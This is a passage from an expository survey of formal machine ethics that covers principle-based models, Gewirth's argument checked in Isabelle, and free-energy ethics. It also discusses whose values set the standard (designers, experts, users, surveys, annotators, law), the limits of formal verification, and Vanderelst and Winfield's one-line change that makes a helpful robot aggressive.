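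It would probably fail another test, Kim and colleagues' requirement to respect autonomy. An agent may not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent, and the shop owner plans to sell the watch. Kim and colleagues argue that an agent who violates someone's autonomy for certain reasons must accept that this person could have the same reasons to violate the agent's autonomy. The agent would then be endorsing interference with its own plans, which they consider a contradiction. This step is questionable, because a chess player can accept that her opponent has a good reason to capture her queen without deciding to lose it, and can consistently try to prevent the capture.

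The autonomy test also depends on what an agent can rationally consider possible. Kim and colleagues describe a driver who can brake for a pedestrian while another car follows closely. Braking passes the test because it might not cause a collision, even if it probably will. Continuing fails because the driver can't rationally believe the pedestrian would be unharmed. The test would give the same verdict if the car behind carried five people and braking had a 95% chance of killing them all. If the modeller thought the pedestrian might still jump aside, continuing would pass too.

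Kim and colleagues' third principle is to maximise total utility among the plans that pass the other two tests. They mention that one could instead maximise the utility of the worst-off person, but they use the total to keep their explanation simple and because they consider it close enough for many practical purposes. They say they do not defend their choice of principles in the paper. A modeller who adopts their method no longer has to judge individual actions, but has to choose the principles, formulate the reasons and measure utility.

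### Gewirth's argument on a computer

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that anyone who acts at all must accept a moral principle. If he succeeded, the principle would not be discretionary for anything that could use an ethics model. His argument starts from the point of view of a single agent:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
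4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I have a right to them, so other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. Every agent has the same right.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated the argument into the language of Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. Isabelle verified the whole proof on an ordinary laptop in less than a second. Another tool, Nitpick, found a small model in which all the assumptions are true, which shows that they don't contradict each other.

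They did not set out to defend Gewirth. Their work shows that his conclusion follows from the assumptions they entered, and it also shows which assumptions he had left out. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which presents the broader framework, describes the problems that the software revealed in the argument as minor. At least one of the missing premises seems to matter a great deal, because it introduces obligation:

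◇φ → O(φ | □ Good(a, φ))

The argument moves from step 4 to step 5 by the bridge principle that if φ is necessarily good for agent a and φ is possible, then φ ought to be the case. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller explain this principle as an instrumental obligation to pursue what one necessarily regards as good.

An egoist could accept that she ought to protect her own freedom, in the sense that it would be irrational for her not to, but deny that anyone else ought to respect it. The formal version can't express this difference because its operator O doesn't specify whose obligation it is. Once her freedom ought to exist, it ought to exist from everyone's point of view, and other people's duties follow. The broader framework paper suggests testing other versions with logics of agency, which can represent who brings something about. Such a version might show whether the argument still works when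 each obligation belongs to a particular agent.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also had to add the premise that someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state is not actually possible. The proof uses this premise to get from "my freedom and well-being ought to be possible" to "nobody ought to interfere with them". But the premise also implies that if a landslide makes someone's well-being impossible, some individual has interfered with it. Their third addition is the principle that if something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. They consider this closer to Gewirth's own text than the usual principle that "ought" implies "can".

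Even if we accept all these premises, the conclusion is too general to replace most of the inputs in an ethics model. The civilians near the supply shed and the workers in the munitions factory all have a right to freedom and well-being, but the principle does not determine whom the drone should protect. A modeller would also have to decide whether a drone that ignores the missile interferes with the civilians or only fails to help them.

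The modeller must also decide who counts as an agent. In the formal version, anything that acts on a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. If the modeller specifies that the drone acts on the purpose of destroying the launcher, the drone has this right too. In 2014 András Kornai proposed using Gewirth's principle to make very capable AI systems respect human rights. This would require such systems to recognise humans as agents.

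### Minimising free energy

Lerma and Peñaloza (2025), in *NAEL*, want machines to develop ethical behaviour without imitating human morality. The name stands for Non-Anthropocentric Ethical Logic. They build on active inference, a theory of action and perception from neuroscience, which describes agents as constantly predicting what they will observe and acting to reduce the difference between prediction and observation. Variational free energy measures this difference:

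F(o) = E_Q[log Q(s) − log P(o, s)]

Here o is an observation and s is a hidden state of the world. Q represents the agent's beliefs about the state, P is its model of how states and observations occur together, and E_Q is the average over Q. Lerma and Peñaloza consider an action ethical if it helps to minimise the expected free energy of the whole system, which is the sum for all N agents plus a term for the environment:

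G_global = Σᵢ E_Qᵢ[Fᵢ] + F_env

Lerma and Peñaloza illustrate this with a program that distributes water in a drought. One plan allocates 70% to the first community, 30% to the second and none to a wildlife sanctuary. The other allocates 40%, 40% and 20%. They say the second plan may have the lower global free energy in the long term because it preserves biodiversity, but they do not calculate this energy. The figures in the next table are invented, and lower numbers are better.

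| Expected free energy | 70 / 30 / 0 | 40 / 40 / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First community | 1 | 3 |
| Second community | 3 | 2 |
| Environment, including the sanctuary | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |
| Total without the environment | 4 | 5 |

The second plan is better if the environment counts; otherwise the first is. The result also depends on whether an agent is a community or a person. Suppose the figures for the communities apply to each resident, and the first community has 100 residents while the second has 10. The totals are then 136 and 323, so the first plan is better even if the environment counts.

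The formula replaces a list of good and bad outcomes with a single quantity, but predictability alone is a poor moral guide, since prisoners whose guards beat them at noon every day know exactly what to expect. Lerma and Peñaloza therefore give the program a function C, which expresses preferences among possible observations and can include the weight of community survival and ecological balance. Someone has to choose the initial preferences, which fill much of the role that labels and rankings have in the drone model.

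The program also contains explicit norms, such as that a community must not go more than a day without water. It is unclear how binding these are. In the description of the architecture, the program first excludes actions that violate its ethical principles and then compares the rest, but in the water example it may choose the plan with lower free energy even if that plan conflicts with short-term obligations. The weights of the obligations can also change as the program learns, so a modeller has to decide whether any norm should be fixed.

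Lerma and Peñaloza further suggest that if the data from the second community are very uncertain, the program may reduce that community's ethical priority in proportion. In a drought, people could then get less water because nobody has installed good sensors in their village, even though the adjustment could look like a purely technical way of handling unreliable measurements.

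## Whose values set the standard

If no principle can supply every label, ranking and weight, they have to come from somebody's judgement. The drone model's reference, or the source of its standard, is the three researchers who wrote it. They could have asked soldiers, civilians living near the supply shed or a sample of the public, and each group might have ranked the facts differently.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

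A common proposal is that machines should follow the combined views of society. Seth Baum (2020), who is not the Baum of Baum and Slavkovik, argues that this proposal has a weak basis because society has no single combined view. Designers have to construct one, and to do so they must make three sets of decisions:

- Standing: whose views to include.
- Measurement: how to find out what those views are.
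- Aggregation: how to combine them into one view that guides the machine.

Designers have to decide whose values set the standard before the machine can consult anyone. In an invented example, a home-care robot notices that its user has skipped a dose of medicine, and its designers want to know whether it should tell the family. They ask two patients, who say no, and three relatives, who say yes.

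If everyone's view counts equally, the robot tells the family by three votes to two, but if only the patients' views count, it stays silent. The result also depends on how the designers measure people's views. If they had asked whether a care robot should ever pass on medical information without permission, one of the relatives might have said no, making the vote three to two against telling. The designers could also ask how strongly people feel, on a scale from −10 to 10. If each patient answers −8 and each relative answers 3, the total is −7 and the robot stays silent, although most of the people asked want it to speak.

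People can also try to change the views that a machine will combine. According to GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which summarises a later paper by Baum, they could even change who belongs to society, for example through fertility policy or genocide. Baum doesn't regard every such influence as bad. A campaign against racism, for instance, also changes the combined view. But someone who wants to promote good influences and resist bad ones needs a standard for telling them apart, and the combined view can't provide it because it is itself being influenced.

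### A majority vote that goes in a circle

Aggregation is difficult even when everyone agrees on who should vote and what the question is. Suppose three people vote on whether a rescue robot should prioritize saving the most lives, saving the most years of life, or helping the worst injured.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Most lives | Most years of life | Worst injured |
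| Ben | Most years of life | Worst injured | Most lives |
| Chloe | Worst injured | Most lives | Most years of life |

Ana and Chloe prefer saving the most lives to saving the most years of life. Ana and Ben prefer saving the most years of life to helping the worst injured. Ben and Chloe prefer helping the worst injured to saving the most lives. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and the majority's preferences form a circle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

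The designers could hold two votes, first between two of the options and then between the winner and the third. In this example, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides whom the robot helps first. If the first vote is between saving the most lives and saving the most years of life, saving the most lives wins and then loses to helping the worst injured.

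The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet studied such cycles, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking. The rule can't meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
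- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats such results as a reason to doubt that combining individual views can settle what values an AI system should have.

Majority preferences can't form a cycle when there are only two options. They also can't when the number of voters is odd, the options lie on one scale, such as from cautious to bold, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so a designer could ask for ratings instead, but would then have to assume that an 8 from Ana means the same as an 8 from Ben. A designer could also leave some options unranked, and *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses proposals of this kind. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the natural result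 would be to leave all three options unranked, so the robot would still have no basis for choosing whom to help.

### Designers

Many formal models take their values from the people who write them. This is quick, and it can give the model a complete set of inputs, because a few people can settle every label and weight among themselves. However, the people the machine affects have not agreed to these choices. Chaput acknowledges this in *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the final chapter of a thesis about software agents that manage energy in a simulated electricity grid. Only the designers chose the moral values and rules, and Chaput thinks users, other stakeholders and moral philosophers should help make such choices.

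Designers' values can also be hard to see from outside. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, tries to work them out from a machine's behaviour. Suppose a car has to decide whether an object ahead is a pedestrian. It can make two mistakes, braking for a harmless object (a false positive) or failing to brake for a pedestrian (a false negative). Its designers implicitly give each mistake a cost when they decide how sure the car must be before it brakes. If they chose the threshold that minimises the average cost, the ratio of the two costs is:

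L_FP / L_FN = (dTPR / dFPR) × (P_P / P_N)

L_FP and L_FN are the losses from a false positive and a false negative. TPR is the share of pedestrians for whom the car brakes, and FPR is the share of other objects for which it brakes. The derivative of TPR with respect to FPR is the rate at which the car detects more pedestrians as its designers accept more false alarms. P_P and P_N are the proportions of pedestrians and other objects on the road.

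In an invented example, 1 of every 100 objects a car encounters on a desert road is a pedestrian. At the chosen threshold, the car would detect another 0.99 percentage points of pedestrians if its designers accepted one more percentage point of false alarms. The ratio of how bad they considered braking for nothing to how bad they considered missing a pedestrian is therefore 0.99 × 1/99 = 0.01, so they treated a miss as 100 times as bad. If somebody drives the same car in a crowded city, 10 of every 100 objects might be pedestrians. If the car detects them equally well, the ratio becomes 0.99 × 10/90 = 0.11, and a miss counts as only about 9 times as bad as braking for nothing.

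In a similar example from Bontempi, a driver in Naples uses a car trained in the Arizona desert. Bontempi concludes that a driver who accepts the car's style implicitly gives human life a lower weight than the designers intended. This seems hasty, because the driver may not know how the car makes decisions or may have no better car to choose. The method also assumes that the threshold was optimal for somebody. If an engineer set it carelessly, the formula would still produce a ratio, but not one that anybody had held. Bontempi tested the method for such yes-or-no decisions on 20 simulated agents whose cost ratios were already known.

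### Ethicists and labelled cases

Designers who don't trust their own moral judgement can ask experts. GenEth, a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, learns from experts' answers to training cases, as MedEthEx does. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) explains that the experts also decide which features are ethically relevant. The program then looks for the most general principle that fits the answers.

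The program describes each action by whole numbers, usually from −2 to 2, that show how far the action promotes or violates each feature. In one example, the features are preventing harm to a patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. Action A scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, while action B scores −1 and 2. If an expert says that B is right, one principle that fits is "choose the action that respects autonomy more". Suppose the expert then considers a confused patient who refuses life-saving treatment. Treating the patient scores 2 and −1, not treating scores −2 and 1, and the expert says that treatment is right. The first principle no longer fits, but a narrower one fits both cases, that an action is right if it is at least 3 points better than the alternative for autonomy and at most 2 points worse for preventing harm. (The confused patient and both principles are invented.)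 The principle the program learns therefore depends on which cases the experts consider, as well as on how they judge them.

Experts can supply careful judgements and explain them, but they disagree, and GenEth's learning method can't handle contradictory cases. If one ethicist chooses A and another chooses B, somebody has to remove one of the answers before the program can learn, and that person has a good deal of influence over the principle it learns.

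Alcaraz and colleagues propose a system that can learn from inconsistent cases. It assigns a weight to each moral reason, meaning a fact that counts for or against an action. Other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. The system scores each action by subtracting the total weight of the reasons against it from the total weight of the reasons for it, and an action is permissible if no alternative scores higher.

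In their example, a person can either eat a piece of cake or give it to a niece.

| Fact | What it counts for or against | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The person promised their mother to eat the cake | For eating it | 2 |
| The person would enjoy it | For eating it | 2 |
| The niece is hungry | For giving it away | 3 |
| The niece would enjoy it | For giving it away | 2 |
| The niece stole a toy earlier | Against giving it away | 3 |

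Eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 2. Then the mother sees the hungry niece and releases the person from the promise, so the promise no longer counts as a reason. The niece also sincerely regrets the theft, which reduces its weight from 3 to 1. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it away scores 4, so the niece should get it.

Alcaraz and colleagues made up these weights. To learn weights from labelled cases, they use a genetic algorithm. It starts with 10 sets of weights and checks how many cases each set gets right. It tends to keep the better sets, combines parts of different sets and makes random changes, and repeats this up to 100 times.

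Alcaraz and colleagues tested their program on 500 artificial cases, using 200 for training and 300 for testing. With 50 different considerations, it gave the correct answer in 90–95% of the test cases, depending on how it combined reasons with the facts that modify them. It still got more than 90% right when 40% of the training cases could have random answers. When every consideration had the same weight, it got 62–73% right. Alcaraz and colleagues say that good weights add 30–40 percentage points, but judging by these figures, the gain is 22–28.

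The correct answers came from weights the researchers had chosen and hidden from the program. The test therefore shows that the program can recover a standard when there is one, but not that ethicists' answers contain a single standard. The program's resistance to random errors also doesn't protect it from errors that all the ethicists share. Errors in different directions tend to cancel out, but if every expert on the panel gives too little weight to autonomy, the program will too.

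Even consistent labels can leave the weights undetermined. Suppose the only labelled case sets the promise against the niece's hunger, and an expert says to give the cake away. Weights of 2 for the promise and 3 for hunger fit this answer, but so do 2 and 5. In a new case, the person would also enjoy the cake, and enjoyment has a weight of 2. Eating the cake now scores 4, so the first pair of weights favours eating it and the second favours giving it away. More labelled cases would narrow the range of possible weights, but someone has to choose those cases.

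### Users

For a machine that mostly affects one person, the obvious reference is that person. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, another chapter of the thesis, Chaput lets the users of the simulated grid settle dilemmas for their own agents. The program works as follows:

1. The agent learns how well each action serves each of four moral values, which include environmental sustainability and inclusiveness.
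2. The user sets a threshold for each value, such as 80% of the best score the agent could have achieved.
3. If an action meets every threshold, the agent performs it. If none does, the situation is a dilemma, and the user chooses an action.
4. The user also sets limits on the kind of situation to which the choice applies, such as a range of times. The agent repeats the choice in any later dilemma within those limits.

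The agent scores the values separately because a single average would hide conflicts. An action that scores 0.5 on two values has the same average as one that scores 1 and 0, but a user may care a great deal which one the agent performs. Users also don't have to put numbers on the relative importance of their values, which Chaput thinks people find hard. Using such numbers also assumes that a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another at a fixed rate.

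In a simulation of 10,000 steps, the agent needed only 42 answers from the user. An earlier version, which grouped situations automatically, had produced 1,826 groups, far too many to ask a person about. However, Chaput was the only user in the test and knew the system thoroughly. The thresholds were also so high that every step was a dilemma, so each answer settled about 240 dilemmas on average. The experiment didn't test whether the user would have made the same choice in each of them. If a user sets the thresholds too low, the agent rarely asks and chooses the action with the highest average score, which is the designer's rule rather than the user's.

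Users have more authority over their own lives than designers or ethicists do, but their authority over other people is weaker. An energy agent's decisions can affect the neighbours and the climate, yet a user who doesn't care about sustainability can set its threshold to zero. The designer chose the four values, and the user can't add a fifth.

Another way to learn people's values is to watch what they do. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of value names and try to learn what each value means in practice, expressed as a score for how well an action or outcome accords with it. They also try to learn how much weight each person gives to each value. One of their two simulated cases concerns firefighters, and the other concerns drivers choosing routes through a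 road network modelled on Shanghai's.

Many different goals can explain the same behaviour, and the weights a person gives to different values are harder to learn when those values favour the same choices. If a driver's fastest route is always the one that uses the least fuel, watching the driver can't show whether speed or fuel matters more. A weight of 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for fuel predicts the same choices as the reverse. The two sets of weights would predict different choices only when a slower route used less fuel, and by then the machine might already be choosing for the driver.

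Learning people's values from their behavior assumes that they act mainly on those values, which is doubtful in everyday life. A driver who is late may speed and still believe that nobody should. A machine that learned from this driver would treat speeding as something the driver values.

### The surveyed public

Some decisions affect so many people that no single user's preferences seem a suitable standard. One example is matching patients in a kidney exchange, which helps people whose willing donors are incompatible with them. The exchange finds groups in which each patient can receive a kidney from another patient's donor. When several arrangements allow the same number of transplants, the exchange needs a way to choose between them. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) based a tie-breaking rule on people's moral preferences in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with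 Human Values*.

Researchers in this area usually show people two imaginary patients and ask who should get the kidney. They then estimate how much weight people give to each feature of a patient, often with the Bradley–Terry model:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ β_F · (A_F − B_F)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that a person chooses patient A or patient B, A_F and B_F are the patients' values for feature F, and β_F is the weight of that feature. Suppose the weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent child. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, and patient B would gain 10 years and has two. Both score 2, so the model predicts people will choose each half the time. If A would instead gain 25 years, A scores 2.5, and the model predicts people will choose A about 62% of the time.

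Weights like these would have a limited effect in a kidney exchange if they were used only to break ties. Suppose A's donor can swap with B's donor or with C's, and either swap leads to two transplants. The weights then decide whether B or C gets a kidney. But if A, B and D could take part in a three-way exchange, it would go ahead whatever C's score was, because it would provide three transplants. This rule gives the number of transplants absolute priority over every feature of the patients, which is also a moral choice.

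Surveys can include people who would never take part in a design meeting, and they may reveal that designers' views are unusual. But the researchers still decide what to ask. One survey of kidney allocation described patients by eight features, including past violent crimes and how much they drank before their diagnosis. The answers could show how much weight people give to a criminal record, but not whether a hospital should be allowed to consider one. The Moral Machine raised the same problem with social status.

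### Whether people give the same answer twice

In most such surveys, each person answers only once, which assumes that people would give the same answers on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this in two studies of kidney allocation. Participants answered questions about 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. Participants nearly always agreed with one another about three of these pairs, and the researchers designed the other three to be controversial.

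*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with many more people and more features. The table shows how often people departed from their usual answer to the same question.

| | Smaller 2024 study | Larger 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 of 30 | 52 of 82 | 404 of 1,410 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Features of each patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
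| Departures on easy pairs | 0.5–1% | 0.4–1% | About 6% at the lowest |
| Departures on harder pairs | 5–10% | 12–14% | Up to about 20% |

The summary of the 2024 paper says that people departed from their more common answer 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs, although the averages for individual pairs go no higher than about 14%. Random answering would give a much higher rate, about 41% over 20 repetitions. That rate is below 50% because even a coin usually produces somewhat more of one result. Still, only 5 of the 52 people in the larger 2024 study answered each of the six questions the same way every time.

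Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of these inconsistencies. In the larger 2024 study, people spent an average of 11–14 seconds on answers that departed from their usual one, compared with 9–10 seconds on the others. Answers changed most when a person's estimated scores for the two patients were close together. The 2025 study also found more changes on pairs that people considered difficult. People therefore tend to be least consistent when they are close to indifferent, which is when a designer would most like to know what they think.

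Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs on average. Models of different people, each trained on all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73%. More than half of the apparent change within a person could come from the limits of the models, because when the researchers simulated someone who followed one fixed policy perfectly, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

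Instability may matter less for a large group than for an individual, because random changes partly cancel out. Suppose 60% of people prefer patient A, and everyone gives the opposite of their real view 14% of the time. A survey would then find 57% for A, so A would still lead, but by less. Changes in a common direction, such as those due to tiredness, would not cancel out. Boerstler and colleagues studied only individuals.

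Keswani and colleagues found evidence that some people relied more and more on the feature they considered most important, possibly because they were getting tired or working out what they really thought. Others kept changing how much weight they gave to different features. An AI model trained on a person's own earlier answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision models were both unstable than for people whose answers and decision models were both stable.

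A designer who wants to follow someone's changing preferences has to decide which ones to use. The latest answers seem best if the person is learning, but the earlier ones seem best if the person is tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which is happening, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. They also warn that their participants were laypeople who considered hypothetical patients for no more than two weeks, so medical professionals might answer differently and views might change more over longer periods. The results exclude more than two thirds of the people who started, mostly because they didn't complete three valid sessions, and the excluded people may have been less consistent.

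### Annotators

Delphi's reference is its annotators, the people who judged the examples it was trained on. Large datasets of this kind cover far more situations than ethicists could discuss, and Alcaraz and colleagues call Delphi's ability to handle new situations impressive. They also consider it a general weakness of such systems that nobody can be sure what moral information the systems have learned.

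A critic can object that the labels describe what certain people think, while the system's output looks like a statement about what is right. If a model has learned from annotators that an act is rude, its answer is good evidence of what those annotators consider rude, but whether it is evidence of anyone else's view depends on who the annotators were. Labels can also hide disagreement. If three out of five annotators consider an act acceptable and the dataset keeps only the majority's answer, the model receives the same label as if all five had agreed. Recording all five answers avoids this, but the designer then has to decide what the machine should do when people disagree.

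Annotators usually judge short descriptions, so they have to fill in the details. For "ignoring a phone call from a friend", one annotator may imagine a friend in trouble, and another may imagine a friend who calls ten times a day. Their labels would conflict even if they agreed about both situations. A survey that describes each patient by the same eight features has less of this problem, but it covers only one kind of decision.

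### Law and company documents

Anyone can check what a written text says, and it stays the same from one day to the next, unlike people's answers. Law has also gone through a public process, at least in a democracy. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests using the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers who have a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. That law already has rules for fiduciaries who serve several people with conflicting interests, and these rules could limit how a machine may combine the preferences of the people it serves.

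One such rule is the duty of impartiality. Suppose a trustee manages money for a widow, who receives the income for life, and for her children, who will inherit the rest. The trustee may not choose investments that produce a high income for the widow and leave nothing for the children. The duty excludes such extreme plans, but it doesn't determine how much income the widow should give up to make the fund grow. A machine that had to obey this duty would still need a rule for choosing among the plans the law allows.

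Law permits many things that people consider wrong, such as lying to a friend. It also differs between countries, so a machine that operates in several needs a rule for deciding which law applies. Some laws have been deeply unjust, so anyone who relies on law as the standard needs another standard for deciding which laws deserve to be followed.

AI companies also publish documents that describe the values and behaviour they want from their models. These documents improve on unstated designer values in one respect, because outsiders can read them, criticise them and compare them with what the models do. But no legislature has passed them, and unless a company gives other people a say in their contents, their authority comes from the company and the designers are still the reference. General words such as "harmful" or "fair" also need interpretation, so two people could train a model on the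 same sentence and get different behaviour. The examples and ratings they use in training then become part of the standard.

### Agreement and correctness

Even if a designer solves all these problems and finds a view that everyone shares, that view could still be wrong. Whole societies have accepted slavery, and an accurate survey of their free citizens would have found support for it. The gap between "is" and "ought" applies here too, since a survey only shows what people think.

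Some anti-realists may reply that a judgement becomes correct when the right people share it, but to choose a reference, a designer would still need someone to say who the right people are. Slaveholders and enslaved people had different attitudes to slavery, and anyone who uses one group's attitudes to determine whether it was wrong has already decided whose attitudes count.

A more modest reply is that agreement can be evidence. Condorcet also showed that if each person is more likely to be right than wrong about a yes-or-no question, and people judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 3 people is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The argument therefore requires reason to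 think that people are reliable about the question and that they judge it independently. People who grew up with the same prejudice don't make independent mistakes.

Another reply doesn't depend on the majority being right. When people can't agree on what is true but need a common rule, a fair way of choosing the rule can give them a reason to accept it. Someone who loses a fair election can believe the voters made a mistake and still accept that the winner may govern. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* describes such an approach, in which people choose principles for AI through voting, discussion and civic engagement, instead of having a machine continually combine their individual views. Discussion also lets people hear objections and change their minds, which a survey with two options doesn't.

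Settling value choices by vote seems right for many decisions. If a hospital has to choose between two defensible ways of breaking ties between kidney patients, the patients have more reason to accept the choice if they had a say in it than if a programmer made it alone. But a fair procedure justifies using a rule without showing that the rule is correct, and most people think no vote could justify some results, such as denying kidneys to a religious minority. A designer who rules out these results in advance needs moral judgements that don't come from the vote.

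The procedure must also include the right people, and a vote can't decide who they are, because that vote would already need a list of voters. For the kidney exchange, the list could include patients, donors, doctors, taxpayers or all of them. Children who may need a kidney in twenty years also have an interest in the rule, but they can't take part.

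## What a claim that an agent is ethical can mean

Suppose designers have settled every input and chosen a reference, and now want to say that their agent is ethical. For a care robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, they could mean at least four things:

- The robot obeys a stated policy, such as never telling relatives about a missed dose without permission.
- Its behaviour passes a threshold, such as answering every call for help within five minutes.
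- Observers approve of it. For example, nurses rate its decisions as highly as those of a human colleague.
- It responds to the right reasons. For example, it gives reminders because the medicine keeps patients well, not because the manufacturer earns money from each dose.

These claims need different kinds of evidence, and one can be true while the others are false. A robot could obey a bad policy perfectly, or win the nurses' approval while serving the manufacturer's profits.

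### Proof that an agent obeys a policy

In 2016, Louise Dennis and colleagues, who developed ETHAN, showed that formal verification can prove that an agent always selects the most ethical plan available according to a specified policy (cited in Drechsler and Plump, *Formal Raising*, 2026). As with the toy model of the delivery robot, such a proof takes the policy as given.

*Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA* (Bonnet, Mermet and Simon, 2017) extends verification to agents whose moral rules conflict. A rule of prudence might limit a car to 30 km/h on black ice, while a rule of respect for other drivers requires at least 80 km/h on a motorway. On an icy motorway the car can't obey both. An "ethical rule" ranks the values behind the moral rules, and the ranking may depend on the context. For example, respect could rank above prudence when the car is on its way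 to an emergency department.

Verification tools check whether a property always holds, but an agent with conflicting rules has to break one of them sometimes. Bonnet and colleagues therefore convert the rules and their ranking into conditions that the agent can always meet:

1. If the higher-ranked rule applies, the agent obeys it.
2. If it doesn't apply, the agent obeys the lower-ranked rule.
3. If both apply and some option satisfies both, the agent chooses such an option.

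A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then tries to show that the agent meets these conditions. If it finds no proof, the agent may have broken a rule, or the prover may have missed a proof.

In Bonnet and colleagues' main example, agents A, B and C are arranging a meeting. C rejects a date and must give the others a reason. C may have a date with A's wife, be ill, think that A organises meetings badly, or have crashed a car that B lent to C. The reasons about A's wife and A's meetings would hurt A, and the reason about the car would hurt B. C ranks respect, which means not hurting people, above honesty. Bonnet and colleagues state which answers C may give A under this ranking. The other two columns follow from their formulas.

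| True reason | C may tell A | C may tell B | C may tell A if honesty ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date with A's wife | Illness or the crash | Date with A's wife | Date with A's wife |
| Illness | Illness | Illness | Illness |
| A's bad meetings | Illness or the crash | A's bad meetings | A's bad meetings |
| Crash of B's car | The crash | Date with A's wife, illness or A's bad meetings | The crash |

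When C ranks respect first, it hides the affair from A but has to tell B, who may well tell A. After crashing B's car, C may falsely tell B that it is seeing A's wife. A prover could certify all this behaviour, because the policy depends only on whether an answer hurts the person who hears it. It could also certify an agent that ranks honesty first. Bonnet and colleagues take the ranking as given and say that constructing it is outside the scope of their paper.

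Drechsler and Plump want to use formal policies while training language models. They build on a proposal called model raising, in which developers teach a model values from the start of its training instead of adding them afterwards. Drechsler and Plump would add properties that a program can check, such as "never endanger human life". Each property has a priority, and some properties are hard constraints. For an action a, vᵢ(a) is 1 if the action violates property i and 0 if it doesn't. The program adds up the violations at each priority level Π:

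V_Π(a) = Σ vᵢ(a), for all properties i with priority Π

The program first rejects any action that breaks a hard constraint, if an alternative breaks none. It then prefers the action with fewer violations at the highest level where the two actions differ. If they don't differ at any level, it reports that the policy does not settle the case.

In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth violates the protection of life, which has priority 100, and lying violates truthfulness, which has priority 50, so the program lies. Given the same choice, the program by Boissier and colleagues would tell the attacker the truth. A verifier could prove that each program obeys its own policy.

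Some consequences of a policy may surprise the people who wrote it. The value of vᵢ is 1 whether an action endangers one person or a thousand. The program would therefore choose an action that endangers a thousand people and involves no lie over one that endangers a single person and involves a lie. In Drechsler and Plump's illustration, non-discrimination is a hard constraint but the protection of life is not. If protecting someone's life required a discriminatory action, the program would choose an action that endangered that person instead.

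Drechsler and Plump don't present their priorities as correct, and say that a proof is always relative to the chosen specification and model of the world. If the model wrongly classes emotional pressure on a user as honest advice, a correct proof won't reveal the mistake. Verification can still exclude a violation completely within the model, whereas ordinary training can only make it rare.

### One line of code in a helpful robot

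The part of a program that determines its values can be very small. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) built a humanoid robot that helps a person, played by a second humanoid robot, win a game. The "person" set off towards one of two buttons, and only the helper knew which was correct. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of the helper's code.

About once a second, the helper went through three steps:

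1. It generated five possible actions, which were to do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, assuming that the person would go wherever it pointed.
3. It scored each outcome and chose the action with the highest score, provided that the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score started from how desirable the outcome was for each robot j:

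qⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(dⱼ − 0.25)))

Here dⱼ is the robot's final distance from the incorrect button. A robot standing on that button gets about 0.08, and one a metre away gets almost 1. The line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed determines how the program uses these two numbers.

| Version | Score of an outcome | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q of the person | Points to the correct button if the person is heading for the incorrect one |
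| Egoistic | q of the helper | Goes to the correct button itself, whatever the person does |
| Aggressive | −q of the person | Points to the incorrect button if the person is heading for the correct one |

All three versions make predictions in the same way and use the same "Ethical Layer", Vanderelst and Winfield's name for this part of the program. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that developing ethical robots also makes unethical ones easier to build. They also conclude that engineering can't prevent misuse, so governance backed by legislation is needed.

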